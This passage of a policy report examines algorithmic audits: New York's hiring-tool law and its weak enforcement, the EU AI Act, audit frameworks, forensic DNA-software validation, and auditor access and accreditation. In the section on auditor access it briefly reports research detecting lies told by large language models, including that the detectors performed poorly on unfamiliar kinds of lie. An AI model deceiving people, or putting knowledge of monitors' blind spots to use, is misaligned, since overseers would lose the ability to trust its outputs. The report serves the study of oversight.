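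They also recommend a public register. Employers would have to submit an audit to it before using a tool, and the register would keep old audits and identify every tool by version number. This would save researchers hundreds of hours, but it would not by itself solve null compliance, because an employer that considers itself outside the law would still submit nothing. The city could reduce that problem by requiring every employer that scores applicants to register and, if it claims an exemption, to state the grounds.

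According to Gerchick and colleagues, an earlier study by Groves and others found that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of the tools and the decision to leave out characteristics such as age and disability. The narrow scope is therefore unlikely to be a drafting mistake.

### Enforcement by complaint

The department relied on complaints to enforce the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that this was an "education-first approach" and that few complaints had arrived (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department wasn't an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the law.

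A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. An applicant who doesn't get the required notice may never find out that software scored them. Even applicants who know may not be able to tell whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply.

For the State Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, staff called 311, the city's general helpline, with made-up complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department received two complaints about such tools during the audit period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an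 AI-assisted local news report.

The department had looked for problems itself only once. It reviewed 32 companies with published audits, chosen from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

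Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing, and one company could account for several of them, so they don't show that more than half of the companies broke the law. But every company in the review had published something, so the review couldn't include the employers most likely to be in breach, which are those with no published audit.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations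 the Comptroller had found, though it might review some.

The refusals undermine the department's main defence, which is that it has little evidence of non-compliance. It lacks that evidence largely because it hasn't looked for it, and it declined the recommendations that would have made it do so.

The law doesn't seem to prevent the department from acting before it receives a complaint, either. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. But the Comptroller's audit concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed, and the statute lets the city go to court over any violation without requiring a complaint. The department can't easily search an employer's files on suspicion alone, but it can check whether a published audit is out of date, for example because it is 18 months old.

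Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. The company stands to gain from stricter enforcement, though its own audits could face closer scrutiny. Its account of the Comptroller's findings is consistent with DLA Piper's.

### A more aggressive department in 2026

Since the Comptroller's audit, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and was known there for aggressive enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale reports in a warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their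 automated hiring tools. Levine set out his AI strategy in autumn 2026, and it emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

More staff could fix much of what the Comptroller criticised, such as lost complaints and careless reviews. But Local Law 144 would still not require employers to publish an audit if they give the score no more weight than an interview, nor would it make a bad audit result illegal.

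The council has been less ambitious. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change the audit requirement. In May 2026 council member Julie Won proposed an office for AI oversight within the department. According to Hoodline, the office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services and recommend enforcement, but it couldn't impose penalties. A better complaints office would help applicants who suspect that software has treated them unfairly, but it would do less for those who don't know that software was involved.

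### The European Union's different choice

New York requires an outside auditor to calculate a few numbers about one kind of scoring system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many more systems and requires much more of the companies that build them, but in most cases it doesn't require an outside auditor.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating job candidates, deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and helping police assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Most types of scoring system that auditors have examined in Europe and the United States would fall under one of these headings. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

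The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but only in its entry on creditworthiness. The entry on public benefits has no such exception and covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Whether it covers a fraud score like Sweden's may therefore depend on whether choosing whom to investigate counts as part of evaluating eligibility. An agency could argue that a caseworker makes that evaluation later, much as the Swedish and British agencies argued that selection does no harm.

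Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for every high-risk use in Annex III except biometrics. A vendor of hiring software can check its system against the requirements, declare that it meets them and put it on the market. The vendor will know far more about the system than a New York auditor with a table of selection rates, but it has an interest in the outcome.

The Act gives companies less room than New York does to decide that the rules don't apply to them. A provider can claim that a system on the list isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles people. Most systems that score job applicants do profile people, so reducing a score's weight from 40% to 30% wouldn't exempt them.

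None of this has yet been tested on a large scale. The EU has postponed its requirements for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Colorado also chose self-assessment in its 2024 AI law, which called for annual impact assessments by deployers but did not require outside audits. The legislature postponed that law in 2025, before it took effect.

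## Frameworks for judging the audits themselves

New York's rule specifies which ratios auditors must calculate, and the EU's AI Act specifies what companies must have in place before they sell a high-risk system. Neither settles what a thorough audit contains, how good the evidence has to be, or who may call themselves an auditor. Researchers have proposed answers to all three questions, but many of the answers are untested. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing AI as part of a larger system and finds that nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

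### Twelve things to examine

Landers and Behrend (2023), in *Auditing the AI auditors*, approach the problem as psychologists. They start with the fact that people who argue about whether a score is biased often mean different things, and they distinguish three lenses:

- **Individual attitudes:** whether a person feels that a decision was fair.
- **Legality, ethics and morality:** whether the decision meets standards that a society has set, for example through its courts.
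- **Technical meanings:** how a field such as statistics, computer science or psychology defines fairness and bias for its own purposes.

People can examine the same hiring tool and disagree about whether it is biased without any of them being wrong, because they may mean different things by bias. Suppose an applicant is rejected for a job because of a game about popping balloons. The applicant may find that unfair whatever the statistics show. A court might ask whether the game rejected some groups more often and whether the employer could justify it. A statistician may use "bias" for any systematic error, including one that affects everybody equally. A psychologist who studies tests may want to know whether the same score predicts the same job performance in every group.

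Landers and Behrend list twelve components of an audit to cover all three lenses. Six concern the model's source data, design, development, features, processes, and outputs. Three concern how the model's users, the people it affects, and outside observers understand the model and its use. The last three, which apply to all the others, are the cultural context, respect for persons, and the integrity of the research behind the developer's claims.

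*Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022) describes a framework that draws largely on psychological testing. It applies to AI the professional standards for measuring people that psychologists and education researchers have developed over about a century. Landers told Erdman that many start-ups don't know the existing legal and ethical standards for hiring with algorithms, and sometimes harm people as a result.

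One idea from testing is especially useful to an auditor who has no data on outcomes. Psychologists use "reliability" in a narrower sense than most auditors do, to mean consistency of measurement. If people take a test twice, their two scores should be similar. A score that is mostly noise can't predict anything well, and the standard theory of testing puts a number on this:

highest possible correlation with an outcome = √reliability

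If applicants play a set of games twice and their two scores correlate at 0.49, the games' correlation with job performance can't be higher than 0.7, the square root of 0.49. An auditor can work out this limit before the employer hires anyone. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* takes a similar approach to personality scores used in hiring. It uses measures of stability from work psychology, and the auditor needs only to submit inputs and read the results.

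The table applies the twelve components to the minimum audit that New York requires. The questions are examples of what an auditor might ask about a hiring tool.

| Component | Example question | Covered by New York's minimum audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Whose records did the developers use to build the tool, and are they accurate? | No, only the source of the audit's own data |
| Design | Is the outcome it predicts a good measure of job performance? | No |
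| Development | How did the developers train the model and choose between versions? | No |
| Features | Which facts about applicants affect the score, and are any of them proxies? | No |
| Processes | Does the same applicant always get the same score? | No |
| Outputs | How accurate are the scores, and how do they differ between groups? | Partly: rates by sex and race, but not accuracy, age or disability |
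| People who use it | Do recruiters understand what a score means? | No |
| People it affects | Do applicants understand the process and consider it fair? | No: employers must notify applicants, but auditors needn't check this |
| Outside observers | Can the public see how the tool performs? | Partly: employers publish the rates, but needn't name the job |
| Cultural context | Does the tool suit applicants unlike those it was developed on? | No |
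| Respect for persons | Can applicants ask for another kind of assessment? | No: employers must explain how to ask, but auditors needn't check this |
| Research integrity | Do the vendor's studies support its claims? | No |

New York's audit covers only parts of two of the twelve components, which keeps it cheap. An audit of all twelve would need a psychologist, a statistician and a computer scientist, and few audit teams include all three. Computer scientists conducted the first pymetrics audit, which did not examine whether the games predict performance.

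The list also has no pass marks and no order of importance. A reader who counted components could rate a tool highly even if its scores predicted nothing, as long as the vendor treated applicants with respect and documented everything. The list includes no guidance for auditors when two measures of fairness conflict, as they did for COMPAS. Landers and Behrend recommend the framework both to internal auditors during development and to independent auditors afterwards, and they hope to develop more precise standards for particular uses. Until those exist, the framework is more useful for finding what an audit has left out than for deciding whether a system passes.

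### Checking claims against fixed criteria

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Khoa Lam and five colleagues at the audit firm BABL AI propose audits that end in a pass or a fail, modeled on financial auditing. In a financial audit, a company prepares its own accounts, and an auditor checks whether they are accurate and follow accounting rules. In what the paper calls a criterion audit, the auditor likewise checks a company's claims about its software against a public list of criteria drawn from a law or standard. Each criterion must be unambiguous and something the auditor can verify or observe. The system complies only if it meets all of them.

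The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion.
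5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

The team wrote 14 criteria for New York's law. Eight cover how to calculate impact ratios and include a test of statistical significance, which the city's rule doesn't require. The other six go further beyond the law. Three of them require the company to make a person or group accountable for the risk of bias, and a more detailed sub-criterion requires that person or group to have influence over changes to the product. The last three require an assessment of the tool's risks.

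Lam and colleagues give an example of why the extra sections matter. Suppose a tool lists candidates for recruiters over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. The risk assessment should reveal this. The auditor checking the impact ratios would then ask whether the company had counted everyone on the list as selected, or only the people a recruiter was likely to see.

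An auditor could run its own tests instead of checking the company's. Lam and colleagues allow for both, but chose checking for New York because it is more efficient when a company already has an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run their own tests lack the distance to judge those tests impartially, though they acknowledge that running the tests may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only checks also tends to inherit the company's decisions about what to test. One who verified only pymetrics' overall impact ratios would have found them correct and missed the positions that failed.

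Audits against fixed criteria would still have clear advantages over those New York has received. Auditors could apply the same criteria to many systems, and readers could compare the results. Readers would also know what the criteria were and could dispute them. A definite opinion, which New York does not require, would also be more useful than a page of ratios. Financial auditors can give four kinds of opinion, one of which is a formal refusal to give one, and investors know what each means. Rules under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, provide for three: positive, positive with comments, and negative.

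The main objection is that a system can meet every criterion and still be poor. Some of the 14 criteria are precise but undemanding, such as the one requiring the company to disclose its impact ratios, however low they are. Others depend on the auditor's judgement. One requires the risk assessment to "demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and a lenient auditor might find almost any evaluation appropriate. The sub-criteria limit this discretion but can't remove it. Lam and colleagues concede that a criterion audit can't be better than the law behind it, and that companies could study the criteria to game them.

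### Audits of DNA software that could all pass

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) tested how much a loosely worded standard permits. They studied software that forensic laboratories use when a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many people contributed, and the software compares the sample with a suspect's DNA to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if not. A ratio of 1,000 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favour. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

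Each laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases. These tests are internal audits, but courts rely on them. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests. At least one federal court has counted compliance with it as a reason to admit the software's results.

The researchers collected five laboratory reports on STRmix, written between 2016 and 2024. For each requirement in ASB 018, they searched every report for a passage that could satisfy it, choosing the most lenient reading wherever the wording was ambiguous. All five reports could pass on this basis. The researchers then compared the reports with what the standard was meant to achieve.

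| What ASB 018 says | What it was meant to achieve | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and related measures | Testing against a level of performance set in advance | One called its results "as expected", with false negative rates of up to 16% |
| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | Testing the software and the analyst together | Two gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst doesn't know in a real case |
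| Perform "sufficient" studies | Measurements that hold up when repeated | One checked the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample, another on eight samples |
| Validation determines the system's limitations | Ruling out types of sample that the software handles badly | None used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

The second row matters because analysts often misjudge the number of contributors. In one laboratory's tests, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then wrongly cleared some people whose DNA was present. The last row matters because federal judges have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. If a laboratory sets no limits, a defence lawyer can't easily argue for exclusion on that ground.

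This supports the objection to fixed criteria, but less strongly than the five passes suggest. Only one of the reports claims to comply with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. The laboratories weren't exploiting its wording, though the study does show that they would have had to change very little to comply. The study also covers only five of probably around 100 such reports in the United States, and those five share much of their language, partly because of a template from STRmix's developers. An official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge of it and perhaps a more critical view. The study judged the audits, so it doesn't show how often STRmix is wrong in real cases.

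ASB 018 would also fail the test that Lam and colleagues set. For example, it tells laboratories to consider the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but nobody can verify whether a laboratory has "considered" something. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and any steps they must complete first. A stricter version of ASB 018 could tell laboratories to measure error rates using their own analysts' estimates of that number, and to name the types of sample for which those rates exceed a maximum set in advance.

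That would fix the vague wording, but a laboratory could still set the maximum at 50%. Someone other than the laboratory has to decide what is good enough. Jin and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers help write the standards, since laboratories will tend to ask for flexibility.

### How much access an auditor needs

Even a well-written criterion is useless if the auditor can't get the evidence needed to check it. Auditors and companies argue mostly about access to the model, which companies resist because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues measured how much that access helps compared with more data or more computing power.

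Researchers trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data. Each model predicted a yes or a no from five facts about a person, including which of two groups the person belonged to. The researchers rewarded some models for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of fairness gaps. A model's fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for the two groups, much like a gap in selection rates. The researchers then trained a second program, the auditor, to estimate each model's gap from limited evidence. They trained it on 1,155 of the models and tested it on 253 that were not used in its training.

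| Resource | Least | Most | How much the average error fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes-or-no predictions | All the model's internal layers | 0.01–0.03 |
| Data | 4 queries | 100 queries | 0.04–0.10, with a fairly large auditing program |
| Computing power | About 500 adjustable numbers in the auditing program | About 200,000 | 0.02–0.10 |

An error of 0.10 is 10 percentage points, so data and computing power made a practical difference, while access made little. Access mattered little because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from the outputs alone. The main difficulty is getting enough of them. Suppose a model says yes to about half of each group. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error of a directly measured gap is 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, it is 1 point. Seeing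 how the model processed the first 100 people reveals little about how it would treat the next 9,900.

The finding about data should apply to real audits, but the finding about computing power probably won't, at least for this task. The simulated auditor needed computing power because it had to learn how to estimate a gap from examples, whereas a human auditor with enough records can simply subtract one average from the other. The experiment also didn't include access to a full copy of the model, which would provide data as well, because an auditor could run as many queries as they liked.

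An auditor cannot use any of the three resources to check whether the predictions were right. Comparing false positive rates would also require data on outcomes, such as the results of Sweden's random checks.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for much deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can see inside a model can search more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that make it fail, and can use tools that help diagnose the cause. By training a copy further, the auditor can also uncover knowledge that the model doesn't normally reveal, or risks that would appear if somebody modified it later. They also want auditors to have access to information from outside the model.

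These arguments are compatible with the experiment because they concern a different question. Ordinary outputs are enough to show whether a hiring score recommends fewer Black applicants, but not whether a general-purpose model could do something dangerous after being modified. Even for general-purpose models, more access has diminishing returns. When Goyal and colleagues trained programs to detect lies by four large language models, access to the first internal layer raised the AUC by an average of 0.13 and access to each further layer by 0.01 or less. On kinds of lie that the programs hadn't been trained on, the AUC averaged only 0.67 even with full access.

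The strongest argument for giving auditors of scoring systems deeper access is that they could see information outside the model, such as the reasons behind the child-welfare system's label.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead argue that auditors should at least be able to query the system and see its outputs, because this gives them concrete evidence about that particular system and works for any type of model. But audited firms can shape the evidence they show, and in another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, access to a model's internals helped detect this more than extra data did.

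Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, and that auditors and companies could trade one for another. In a fairness audit, such a trade could benefit both sides. A vendor that refuses to open its model could hand over complete records of its scores, as pymetrics did for its second audit, and the auditor would probably learn more about fairness from those records than from the code.

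### Who vouches for the auditor

Anyone can sell an AI audit in New York, because the city neither approves auditors nor lists them. Lam and colleagues, who conduct such audits, warn that little stops an auditor from making audits easy to pass to attract clients. Companies can then look for the auditor most likely to approve their tool, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 40% chance of approving a borderline tool. A company that can consult all three before hiring one has a 78% chance of finding at least one who would approve it. Strict auditors lose business in such a market, so asking auditors to be strict voluntarily won't work for long.

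Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, attempted the first broad survey of the field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or related work, received 152 responses to a questionnaire, and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit themselves. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The paper makes six recommendations:

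1. Require independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is involved in decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of an audit's key findings.
4. Consider harm that has happened to real people, and set up a standard way to report it.
5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and possibly accredit them.

New York's law, passed the year before, at least partly follows the first three and ignores the rest. The survey found wide support for putting audits into law but disagreement about how much of the results to publish, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The summary lists cost, lack of access and companies' uneven commitment to acting on recommendations among the main obstacles. The sample may not have been representative, and the field has grown since 2022. But Schiff and colleagues (2024)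 still found unclear regulations and few established best practices when they interviewed auditors.

The paper also shows how loosely people use the word "independent". When pymetrics marketed its first audit as a third-party one, researchers objected in an open letter because the company had paid for the audit and its employees had co-written the audit paper. Another hiring vendor, HireVue, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of an audit and requiring people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Accreditation could address such cases by giving somebody the power to define these terms and discipline auditors who misuse them.

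Some formal standards for auditors now exist. In July 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems (ISO (2025)). An AI management system is a company's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes what it should contain. The new standard covers certifiers' competence and consistency, including criteria for their staff (BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025)). Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025)).

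Under this arrangement, an accreditation body checks the certifier and the certifier checks the company's procedures, but nobody has to check a particular score. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.5, provided it had proper procedures for managing AI risks. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* also notes that the standard doesn't cover individual AI systems and that few organisations have adopted it yet. A certificate of this kind gives useful information about how a company is run, but a buyer could easily mistake it for an audit of the product.

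Others want governments to be involved. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call for compulsory audits of the data, the model and its deployment, carried out by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* proposes a permanent board, like those in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting, to update auditing methods as the technology changes. Such a board could have revised ASB 018 once it became clear that existing practice already met the standard.

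Financial auditors of American companies had long had professional qualifications and written standards when a series of accounting scandals led Congress, in 2002, to create a board to inspect them. Qualifications evidently weren't enough without inspection. But each additional inspector must also be trustworthy, a problem that Lam and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power, call the "regress of mistrust". One way to avoid this problem is to publish the data and method so that readers can check the result themselves, as Barenstein did when he found the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data without needing accreditation.

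### Asking what the system is for

An accredited auditor with full access could still confirm that a system does something it shouldn't do at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that most technical audits start after an institution has chosen its objective, and so rarely question it. Their main example is the health score that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, which they describe as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They use the term "bias laundering" for what can follow. A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, and the public then hears that the system has passed an audit. They want every important audit to answer four questions:

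- **Who defined the problem?** The audit should name who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought the proxy was a good one.
- **Who controls the system?** It should disclose who owns the data and the model, and whether a public body could change vendors without losing essential data or services.
- **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** It should count delays, paperwork and appeals as costs of the system, even when applicants or claimants bear them.
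- **Who can contest a decision?** It should check that people can correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a remedy in time.

The critique applies fully to New York's audits and largely to criterion audits, since an auditor who checks compliance with a law has to accept that law's purpose. It applies less to Landers and Behrend's framework, whose components include a model's design and respect for the people the model affects.

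Much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for is as easy to verify as an impact ratio. An auditor can check contracts to see whether a city may test its vendor's software, and can measure how long payments stop during an investigation. Ragnedda and Ruiu also suggest adding their questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, which would avoid the expense of a separate audit.

It is harder to judge whether a system's purpose is legitimate, and auditors have no special authority to do so. Reasonable people disagree about whether a city should score welfare applicants at all, and an auditor paid by the city has an obvious reason not to object. Ragnedda and Ruiu would give affected communities a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it. Amsterdam partly did this with Smart Check, but went ahead against its Participation Council's advice.
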